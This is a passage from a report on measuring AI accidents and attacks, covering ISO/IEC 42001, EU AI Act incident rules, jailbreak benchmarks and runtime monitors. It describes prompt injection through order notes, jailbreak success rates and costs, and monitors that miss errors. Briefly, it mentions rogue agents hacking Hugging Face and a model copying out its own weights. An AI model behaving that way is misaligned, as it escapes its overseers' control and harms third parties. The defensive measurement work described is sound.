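Although the two standards have matching clauses, one set of metrics probably could not satisfy both. ISO 14001, on environmental management, has the same clause 9, and a company might use it to track tonnes of waste, which do not measure information security. The shared text describes how to choose and review metrics, and Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves organisations free to decide what they monitor and measure.

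Sharing the procedure is still worthwhile. ISO/IEC 42001 allows an audit to combine several disciplines, so the retailer could audit its security and AI systems together. A single management review could also cover the two systems, and managers who see accident and attack figures side by side might notice that both got worse after the same software update.

The requirements on risk assessment allow the retailer to assess accidents and attacks differently. It must assess the realistic likelihood of each risk "where applicable", and its method should give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The retailer could therefore record a likelihood for accidents and a grade of exploitability for attacks.

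### What one company measured

TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, has been building an AI management system for Sidekick, an assistant that answers employees' questions using the company's documents and program code. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. The company compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with these systems, particularly the one that followed ISO/IEC 27001, to see what it still had to do.

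The company chose three areas to focus on: AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continuous improvement. Leadership, roles and training were not among them. The company already monitored its information security, so if matching clauses led to matching metrics, monitoring should have been one of the easiest parts to carry over. This is only one company, but its experience suggests that the monitoring clause is easier to carry over than the measurements.

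The new monitoring system recorded the number of messages and users, the average response time and the number of messages per session. It also broke down use by department, job title, individual and type of question. The number of prompts exceeded 500 in March and April 2025 and 250 in May and June. Conversations rarely averaged more than five questions, and on some days the average response time rose to 46 seconds.

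These figures show whether people use Sidekick, but not how often it gave a wrong answer or whether anyone tried to make it reveal a document they had no right to see. A slow day could mean an overloaded server, unusually long questions or someone extracting documents in bulk. The company also interviewed 24 people in its IT department, and 13 of them said that the answers lacked technical detail, which is useful evidence about quality but does not give an error rate.

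Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point, with evaluations of the language model itself and channels for reporting quality and safety incidents as possible later additions. The case shows that a company can make real progress on clause 9 before it has a metric for either accidents or attacks, but it doesn't show that the standard leads to poor monitoring.

### A measurement plan for the refund agent

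The retailer can do better by choosing its metrics before its dashboard. Suppose its agent has the automatic order check and pays out 20,000 refunds a month. The plan below has six metrics, each with a named owner who must act when that metric reaches its threshold.

| Metric and timing | Formula | Owner | Threshold | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errors, monthly | Refunds blocked by the order check ÷ conversations × 1,000,000 | Product manager | Running total reaches four | Accidents |
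| Sudden bursts, continuous | Refunds blocked by the order check since midnight | Security manager | Two | Both |
| Errors that got past the check, monthly | Wrongful refunds found ÷ 500 paid refunds chosen at random | Finance manager | One wrongful refund | Both |
| Known attacks, after every update | Messages that make the agent approve a wrongful refund ÷ 300 stored attack messages | Engineering manager | One success | Attacks |
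| New attacks, quarterly | Testers who make the agent approve a wrongful refund within 10 hours ÷ 10 testers | Security manager | Five testers | Attacks |
| Complete records, weekly | Paid refunds with a full conversation log ÷ all paid refunds | Compliance manager | Below 100% | Both |

The running total for agent errors works as before, with two subtracted each month, and should give a false alarm only about once in 45 years. An attack would also raise this figure. Staff should count any attack they identify separately, or the accident rate can't be usefully compared with later months.

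With one blocked refund a month on average, two will fall on the same day by chance about once in five years. If a fraudster uses the rare wording 200 times a day, spread evenly, the second blocked refund will come within about a quarter of an hour. A faulty update could cause the same alarm. A fraudster who tries once a day will usually stay below the threshold but will raise the monthly count to about 31.

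The two counts of blocked refunds don't include the refunds obtained by a fraudster who has learned which orders the check gets wrong. To find these, the finance team needs evidence that the check does not use, such as the courier's delivery records. If the fraudster obtains 400 refunds in a month, a random sample of 500 is almost certain to include at least one of them. If she obtains 20, the chance is only about 40%. If the sample contains no wrongful refunds, the upper limit on their rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which still allows 120 a month.

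Resending stored messages from known attacks shows whether an update has reopened an old flaw. If none of 300 such messages succeeds, the success rate for messages of the same kind is probably below about 1%, but this result is no evidence about messages that nobody has thought of yet.

The testers cover some of that gap by looking for new attacks. Suppose a tester needs 40 hours on average to find a wording that works, and so has a 22% chance of succeeding in 10 hours. Five or more of the ten testers will then succeed in about 5% of tests, which is an acceptable rate of false alarms. If a change to the agent cuts the average to 10 hours, five or more will succeed in 88% of tests. The engineers should fix every flaw that a tester finds. If five or more testers succeed, the retailer should also stop the agent from issuing refunds until it passes another test.

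**Completeness of records** is a measure of the management process, and the other figures depend on it. A target of logging 99.9% of conversations would allow 1,000 a month to go unrecorded. The conversations of the fraudster who stole 400 refunds in an afternoon could all be among them. Random faults are unlikely to lose exactly the conversations that matter, but an attacker who can delete logs will choose those to delete.

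Only three of the six metrics serve both purposes, and two of those help mainly by starting an investigation or preserving its evidence. The retailer should not average the six into a single score. If five were within their thresholds, a dashboard could report 83% compliance in a quarter when nine of ten testers had succeeded. The plan also leaves out the public forum, because one post with the rare wording is enough to act on and a weekly count would add little.

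Someone other than the owner should evaluate each result, to limit the effect of Goodhart's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division, requiring developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A small retailer may not have enough people to fill every role, but its finance manager can at least check the product manager's figures.

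### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts legal duties on companies, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that handles refunds would probably fall outside these areas, but if the retailer built and sold a similar system for screening job applicants, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

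Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. One is about resilience to errors and faults, and suggests backups as a solution. The other is about attempts to exploit the system's vulnerabilities, for instance by poisoning its training data or giving it inputs that cause mistakes. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not require a corresponding figure for resistance to attack.

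Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on how the product performs throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the product still meets the Act's requirements. These include Article 15, so tracking only accuracy in normal use would not be enough. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan.

The Act originally required the European Commission to set a binding template for this plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, replacing the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change is meant to give companies more room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Like the ISO standards, the law therefore leaves many of the measurements to the company.

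artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to harms that include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The definition depends on the harm, not on intent, so if a medical system gives a fatal recommendation, the provider must report it whether a software fault or a hacker caused it.

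This makes the number of reports a lagging indicator that mixes accidents with attacks. The count excludes failed attacks and serious vulnerabilities that a provider finds and repairs before anyone is hurt. Regulators will need to record causes separately to learn from the total.

Providers must report an incident as soon as they have established a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after they become aware of the incident. They may send an incomplete report first. This is sensible because it can take much longer than 15 days to tell an attack from an accident.

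Providers must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence, but it could be awkward during an attack, when engineers want to change the system immediately. A provider should keep a copy of the affected version and its logs, and have a short first report ready to send.

Other laws can split incident reports between regulators. In finance, companies report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, they need to report an AI incident separately under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights, as discrimination in lending does. A regulator who counted only AI Act reports could therefore miss a hacked loan model.

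### When the duties apply

The amending law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply to systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, so these two articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the law did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An authority therefore probably could not enforce the two articles against many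 companies before December 2027.

The supporting documents are late too. The European Commission opened a consultation on Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had still not published the final guidance in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Technical standards could eventually supply some of the missing detail. A company that follows an EU harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The harmonised structure of ISO standards has no such legal effect, despite the similar name. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updated in October 2026, records only one published harmonised standard for AI, on quality management. That standard is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, so certification to ISO/IEC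 42001 does not prove that a company complies with the Act.

### Incidents under the general-purpose AI code

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language model a retailer might build its agent on. Article 55 requires developers of models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Safety and Security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice describes how a developer can comply. The code is voluntary, and following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

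Under Commitment 9 of the code, developers agree to look for serious incidents, including through outside sources, and to record what happened, the chain of events, the harm and their response. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission published a matching template in November 2025. The deadlines for a first report are mostly the same as for high-risk systems, with one important addition.

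| Event | High-risk system, under Article 73 | General-purpose model, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, so regulators have reason to want a report before anyone has been harmed. This makes the category closer to a leading indicator than anything in Article 73. The category also includes a model copying out its own weights, so it doesn't count only attacks. If nobody intended the copying, it is an accident for the developer, though it could look much like a theft in the logs.

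Whether an incident is classified as an accident or an attack can also depend on who reports it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a warning from the EU's technology chief about incidents such as a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents. This was an attack for Hugging Face but an accident for OpenAI, assuming that nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen. If both companies reported it, a regulator could count one event twice, under different causes.

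In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A developer with a common incident log could quickly report how many incidents it had recorded, but that total would be hard to interpret without an estimate of how many its monitoring had missed.

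## Experiments: the same AI system under ordinary and hostile conditions

An incident count depends on who used a system and whether anyone attacked it. In an experiment, researchers choose the inputs, so they can test the same system under ordinary and hostile conditions and compare the results.

Such experiments can measure how much worse a system performs under attack, and whether the systems that do best in ordinary conditions also do best under attack. Suppose the retailer tests three models for its refund agent, and they wrongly pay out on 1%, 2% and 3% of ordinary requests. If testers' attacks on them succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively, all three do much worse but their ranking is the same, so the retailer could have picked the best model from the ordinary test alone. If the attacks instead succeed 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, a retailer relying on the ordinary test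 would have picked the model that does worst under attack.

Researchers usually measure how well one set of scores predicts another with the correlation coefficient r. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if the line falls, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution together, the chance that the better of two models on one test is also the better on the other is:

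1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.24, the chance is 58%, which is little better than tossing a coin. With r = 0.76, it is 77%.

### A broken defence that still helped

Image recognition has the longest record of such tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built two sets of altered pictures for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The first set contains pictures altered by one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur or noise, at five levels of severity. The second contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, which they used to count how often a model changes its answer.

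They then tested a model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. On the sequences, the model changed its answer 41% less often with the defence than without it. A team that judged the defence only by its attack success rate would have discarded it and lost this improvement in ordinary use. Qi and colleagues cite this result to support their advice to judge safeguards separately with and without an adversary.

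However, the 41% measures stability rather than accuracy, and a model that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable. The figure also comes from one defence on one small model, so it shows that the two kinds of robustness can diverge but not how often they do.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a classifier's robustness score can improve just because it makes fewer errors on clean pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, made on average about 77% as many errors on corrupted pictures as AlexNet, an older one, but it also made fewer errors on clean pictures. When they counted only the errors that corruption added, ResNet-50 did slightly worse, with 105% as many as AlexNet.

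### Robustness beyond accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made this correction central to a much larger study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which covered 204 models in 213 test conditions. They tested whether robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, predicts robustness to natural ones. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test.

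Accuracy on the original photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly for models trained in the standard way. Taori and colleagues therefore asked how far a model does better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. They call this its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the ordinary test

If models with 90% accuracy on the old photographs typically reach 82% on the new ones, a model that scores 90% on the old and 76% on the new has an effective robustness of −6 points. It may still be more accurate on the new photographs than a model that has positive effective robustness but is less accurate on the old ones.

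Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruption and at −0.05 with robustness to attack. How well a model resisted attacks therefore did not predict whether it would do unusually well on new photographs.

Taori and colleagues tested models on groups of nearly identical video frames and counted only the worst answer in each group. On one set of videos, models trained to resist attacks did 6.7 points better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than ResNet-50 models without this training, so a developer who saw only the first figure might deploy the less accurate model.

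There were exceptions. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one attack-trained model beat its expected accuracy by 22.7 points and its counterpart without attack training by 5.7 points. Resistance to attack can help with some natural changes, but an average over many changes doesn't show which ones.

Later work on street scenes appears more encouraging. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a picture as road, person, car and so on. Average performance under artificial corruption correlated at 0.76 with performance on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. For individual conditions, the correlation ranged from 0.87 for snow to 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for night, which was compared with artificial changes in brightness.

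This result is consistent with the 0.24. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, and generally better models score higher on both tests, which raises the correlation. Taori and colleagues removed that effect. A company choosing between finished models can use the raw correlation, because it wants the better model whatever the reason, but it needs the corrected one to decide whether a particular robustness technique works.

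### Choosing a model and changing one

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares ordinary corruption directly with attack, which neither correlation does. It covers 76 models that label pixels and 61 that locate objects. For each model, it records the lowest score under any type of corruption and the performance under attacks that may change the picture only within a fixed limit.

For the pixel-labelling models, the answer depended on how the researchers set that limit. One common type of attack made nearly all the models fail completely, so it could not be used to rank them. Under a weaker type, performance on clean pictures correlated strongly with performance under attack. The correlation between performance on corrupted pictures and performance under attack was positive but not strong. For the models that locate objects, even the correlation between clean performance and performance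 under attack was weak.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares different models, and the relationship between scores can reverse when developers change a single model. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found that, within the same architecture (basic network design), there was a trade-off between resistance to attack and robustness to natural changes. Suppose a small model withstands 20% of attacks and reads 60% of foggy pictures correctly, while a large one manages 30% and 75%. Comparing the two suggests that the scores rise together. But if the large model is then trained against attacks, the scores could move in opposite directions, with its attack score rising to 45% and its fog score falling to 70%.

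The second comparison matters more for monitoring because, once the retailer has chosen a model, it mostly compares this month's version with last month's. A strong correlation across the models on the market would not justify skipping the attack test after an update.

Newer models that process both images and text are still vulnerable to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked the images given to two families of open models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and found that models with higher scores on standard benchmarks were not necessarily more robust. The study tested too few models to estimate how strongly benchmark performance and robustness are related, but its result is a reason not to assume that they are.

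*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two image-reading components hardened against attack also resisted ordinary corruption better than earlier hardened components. It measures the percentage of performance a model loses between the mildest and the most severe corruption. By that measure, a model that falls from 50 to 45 looks better than one that falls from 80 to 60, although the second performs better at every level of corruption. The comparison with other hardened components also doesn't show whether hardening itself improved resistance to ordinary corruption.

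### Monitors for an automatic landing

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and can reject an input or output that appears dangerous. In principle, it could protect against both accidents and attacks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three families of monitor on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

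They start from the idea of a data threat, which is an input that could make the model fail. They distinguish three kinds and assign a family of monitors to each:

- The aircraft may be outside the conditions the system was designed for, such as approaching at too steep an angle. An operating-domain monitor compares its position and angle with approved ranges.
- The conditions may be permitted but unlike the training data. A distribution monitor checks four properties of the picture, including brightness and the number of edges, against the values in the training pictures.
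- The picture may resemble the training data and still cause an error. A model-scope monitor compares numbers inside the model with those it recorded when the model was right.

The test set consisted of 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. The model got about 20% of the pictures wrong, either by missing the runway or by marking the wrong place. Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness at three levels. They report errors caught and correct results rejected as shares of all pictures. Dividing errors caught by the total number of errors, and correct results rejected by the total number of correct results, shows more clearly how well a monitor distinguishes the two.

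| Monitor | Wrong results rejected, original pictures | Correct results rejected, original pictures | Wrong results rejected, severe noise | Correct results rejected, severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distribution | 20% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% | 6% | 46% |

On the original pictures, only the model-scope monitor did much better than rejecting pictures at random. Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of wrong results and 39% of correct ones. The error rate among the pictures they let through was 18%, only slightly below the 20% for all pictures. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

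In severe noise, the distribution monitor stopped every error by rejecting every picture. That may be acceptable if severe noise is rare and the pilot can take over. The model-scope monitor rejected correct results far more often than wrong ones. With one kind of blur at medium strength, the distribution monitor caught only about 16% of the errors, probably because the blur left the four properties within their normal ranges.

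The experiment did not include any attacks. Dario and colleagues mention deliberately altered pictures as a known source of errors on familiar-looking inputs, so detecting them would fall to the model-scope monitor. That monitor did worst in noise, but this does not show how it would do against an attacker. A fair test would let an attacker try to mislead the runway model and the monitors at the same time. The distribution monitor might be easy to evade, since a small change to a picture need not alter its brightness or number of edges much. The operating-domain monitor would not detect a change to the picture, because it gets the aircraft's position from other instruments.

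The three families therefore complement one another against the accidents in this experiment, but using them together means rejecting many pictures. An operator who wants to claim protection against attack would need separate evidence, no matter how good the results for fog and blur become.

### Language models with and without a jailbreak

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has run one of the most direct comparisons of language models under ordinary and hostile conditions. Its AILuminate safety benchmark tests whether a model gives harmful responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and suicide. A jailbreak version disguises the benchmark's prompts with known attack techniques. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, gave each of 39 models 1,200 plain prompts and then several disguised versions of each prompt. Another language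 model judged whether each response broke the benchmark's rules.

On average, 79.9% of responses to the plain prompts were acceptable, compared with 60.1% of responses to the disguised ones. The share of violations doubled from about 20% to 40%. Goel and colleagues call this 20-percentage-point difference the resilience gap. The comparison uses a common scale, because the requests, the judge and the rules stay the same while the conditions change.

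The plain prompts that represent "ordinary conditions" already invite a harmful response, so the 20% is not the share of normal conversations that end in harm. Some of these prompts could come from a person in distress or someone who trusts a chatbot's medical advice, and a bad answer to them would be an accident. Others ask for help with a crime, which is attempted misuse. None of them test whether the refund agent misreads a delivery date. The benchmark measures how much disguising a prompt raises the risk of a harmful answer, which is only part of the difference between accident and attack.

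The judge also makes mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked it on a set of 921 examples with known answers, altered with the attack techniques. It missed 17.1% of real violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. If t is the true share of violations, a judge with these error rates would flag:

0.829 × t + 0.297 × (1 − t)

A judge with these error rates would flag 29.7% of responses even if all of them were acceptable. The judge flagged only 20.1% of responses to the plain prompts, so its false positive rate must be lower there. If the error rates do hold for the disguised prompts, a flagged share of 39.9% means that about 19% of the responses were actually unacceptable. Much of the apparent gap between plain and disguised prompts could then come from the judge's errors.

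That calculation is a warning rather than a better estimate, because the 921 examples may have been harder to judge than typical responses. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but argue that its results are stable enough to grade models. To measure the gap, they would need to hand-check samples of both plain and disguised responses and correct each figure separately.

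A smaller test with pictures adds some evidence that the gap is real. Five models that read both pictures and text gave acceptable responses to 83.3% of plain prompts and 58.0% of disguised ones. The judge in this test was much more accurate, with error rates of 5.5% and 9.0%, but Goel and colleagues measured these only on plain prompts.

### Whether the ranking changes

MLCommons converts each model's share of violations into a grade, with the same boundaries for both tests. Below 0.1% is Excellent, up to 7.7% is Very Good, up to 23.1% is Good, up to 46.3% is Fair, and anything higher is Poor. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the results for the 39 language models, 35 of which had a lower grade under attack. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two. No model scored better under attack than without it.

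Five of the six models fell from Good to Poor. Each model's share of violations must have at least doubled, from less than 23.1% to more than 46.3%. A buyer who saw only the grade from ordinary conditions could not have told these five apart from other models graded Good.

Still, few pairs of models can have reversed order by grade under attack. A reversal requires the better model to fall two grades and the worse one to fall none. Six models fell two grades and four fell none, so at most 24 of the 741 possible pairs reversed. The ordinary grade was therefore a useful rough guide to the grade under attack, though grades are too coarse to show how often models within the same grade changed places.

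The published averages by hazard show the same pattern. Across the 12 categories, the correlation between acceptable responses with and without attack works out at 0.86. Sexual content is an outlier, with the lowest scores in both tests, but excluding it only lowers the correlation to 0.82. Models tend to be weakest under attack on the subjects where they are already weak. The category that includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is a partial exception, with an average score on plain prompts but the third-lowest under attack.

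These correlations concern subjects averaged over all models, so a buyer cannot use them to choose a model, but a developer could use them to decide which subjects to test first. If money for attack tests is limited, the developer could start with the subjects that have the worst ordinary scores, then add any subject where even a rare failure would be serious.

The 39 models are not a representative sample either. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and skipped any that did not run easily. The prompts were in English, and because they came from a public practice set, some developers may have trained their models on them. MLCommons planned a full version of the jailbreak benchmark for early 2026 but still describes the benchmark as a draft release.

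### Different attacks give different rankings

The hostile score in the AILuminate test is an equally weighted average over many attack techniques. Goel and colleagues found that two of the techniques had a large effect overall, while the least effective had almost none. Nearly every technique lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, but nearly every technique also raised some model's score above its score on the plain prompts. A score can improve under attack because a disguised prompt can confuse a model so much that it gives no useful answer.

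An attacker can choose the most effective technique, so the average success rate across techniques can understate the risk. Suppose 18 of 20 techniques never work on the refund agent and the other two work 90% of the time. The average success rate is 9%, but an attacker who knows which two work succeeds 90% of the time. A second agent that fails 15% of the time against each technique has a worse average but might be much safer against that attacker. Adding weak techniques to a benchmark also lowers the average success rate without making any model safer.

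Model rankings also change with the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. The two attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. In longer conversations, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell by 34.7 points for Amazon's Nova Lite.

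That shows that at least one pair of models changed places. Nova Lite's rate for single messages must have been at least 34.7% for it to fall so far, so it was easier to attack than Gemini 3 Pro. In longer conversations, its rate was at most 65.3%, so it was harder to attack than Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer looking for the more resistant of the two would choose Gemini 3 Pro based on the single-message test and Nova Lite based on the longer conversations.

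Cisco also notes that many ordinary safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with a model's general capability than with safety, so capability may be a confounding factor. Taori and colleagues corrected for the same problem in image recognition. If more capable models understand both plain and disguised requests better, the two scores may rise together for reasons largely unrelated to the safeguards. A test of whether one score predicts the other should therefore compare models of similar capability.

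FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to make them reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, its testers found no general-purpose jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, and Grok was jailbroken for $24 in its weakest subject.

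Cost is close to the measure of effort that Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993, and it is easier to interpret than a success rate averaged over techniques. Costs differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models, so general capability alone is unlikely to determine how well safeguards hold. But the $14,000 figure reflects only the attacks that the testers tried, and someone could find a cheaper one at any time. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that new defences often fail quickly against new attacks.

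For language models, a poor ordinary score is a good reason to expect a poor score under attack, but a good ordinary score is much weaker evidence of a good score under attack. Five models graded Good without attack were graded Poor with it, and even a score under one attack can fail to predict the score under another. The retailer could reasonably use an ordinary test to reject bad models cheaply, but it should choose among the rest by testing them with the attacks it is most likely to face.

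### Agents

People other than the user can attack an agent such as the retailer's, which complicates the comparison. OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark for agents that operate a computer, separates misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harmful behaviour that nobody prompted. Prompt injection is an attack on a user who may be honest, and unprompted harmful behaviour is an accident.

The retailer could build a similar small test with 100 tasks in which a customer lies about a parcel, 100 in which an order note contains hidden instructions to pay a refund, and 100 ordinary requests. Suppose an update changes the results as follows.

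| Type of task | Harmful outcomes before the update | Harmful outcomes after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lies about a parcel | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Hidden instructions in an order note | 5 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Ordinary request | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| All tasks | 9% | 8% |

The overall rate has fallen slightly, although hidden instructions now work almost three times as often. A plausible cause is that the engineers taught the agent to rely less on customers' statements and more on the order record. That would reduce misuse but make it easier for anyone who can write in the record to manipulate the agent. The retailer would see the problem only if it tracked the three rates separately.

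An agent that refused every request would score zero in every row, so the retailer should also record how many of the 100 ordinary requests the agent completes correctly. It should repeat that count with hidden instructions in some of the order notes, because an attack that makes the agent stop working also does harm, even if no money is lost.

Common standards for such tests will still take some time to develop. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a benchmark for agent reliability as work in progress, while the consortium's chatbot tests already cover more than 100 models.

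### From test scores to risk in use

A benchmark score is a share of test prompts, and its author decides how many prompts of each kind to include. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues object to calling such a rate a probability of harm, because it ignores how often people make each kind of request. They propose a simple adjustment:

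adjusted rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using request shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 15.2%. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of the real conversations, and requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. Multiplying each failure rate by its request share gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content. The sevenfold difference in the test becomes a roughly 800-fold difference in use. The paper's table lists 1,200 per million for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.

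The adjustment assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, but many real requests for sexual content may be milder. It also leaves out severity, so the retailer should not conclude that self-harm deserves 800 times less attention. Within those limits, it is a sensible way to turn an ordinary test score into an expected number of accidents.

The same adjustment fails for attacks, because an attacker chooses how often to send each request and can keep repeating the ones that work, as with the refund agent's rare wording.

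## Field data: incident records, providers' reports and practitioners' accounts

Records of a deployed system's use could show how often accidents and attacks happen, because real customers and attackers choose the requests it receives. But somebody has to notice each event, report it and work out its cause. Public incident databases depend on all three steps, and the last is often the hardest.

### How incident databases record intent

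The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. One of its classification schemes, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has a field for intent. In July 2026, the scheme's page covered 988 incidents, of which 560 (57%) were classified as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as neither.

The scheme counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing some goal. That includes harm caused by a fraudster who clones a voice to trick a pensioner, or by a company that deliberately programs its system to deceive customers. Neither needs to attack an AI system, so these figures do not mean that 57% of incidents were accidents and 42% were attacks.

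The figures on the same page imply that at most 8% of the 988 incidents were classified as attacks on AI systems. The scheme gives each incident one risk category, and attacks on AI systems fall under privacy and security. That category has only 76 incidents, some of which are unintentional leaks. Another 193 incidents are classified as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Some of these may have started with a jailbreak, but they can't also be classified as attacks.

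The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs a tracker based on the database, found that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and scams. Systems that generate video, voices or pictures now account for about half of reported incidents. Deepfake scams probably explain much of the rise in intentional incidents, so the trend is weak evidence that attacks on customer-service agents are becoming more common. The share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period, but the number of such failures may still have risen. If such failures went from 60 out of 100 incidents to 120 out of 300, their share would fall from 60% to 40% while their number doubled.

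A language model assigns these labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested this approach by comparing eight models with two human reviewers. On questions of cause, which include intent, every model matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the reviewers had matched each other. But the test used only ten incidents, so even a model that judged intent correctly in all ten could have a true error rate as high as 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The initiative plans a larger test.

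May, Krüger and Leich classified incidents differently in *SoK* (2024). They examined 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023, drawn from four databases, and recorded separately what each incident put at risk and whether it began with the system misbehaving or a person misusing it.

| What the incident put at risk | Misbehaviour | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 123 | 9 | 132 |
| Security only | 31 | 31 | 62 |
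| Both | 25 | 21 | 46 |
| All incidents | 179 | 61 | 240 |

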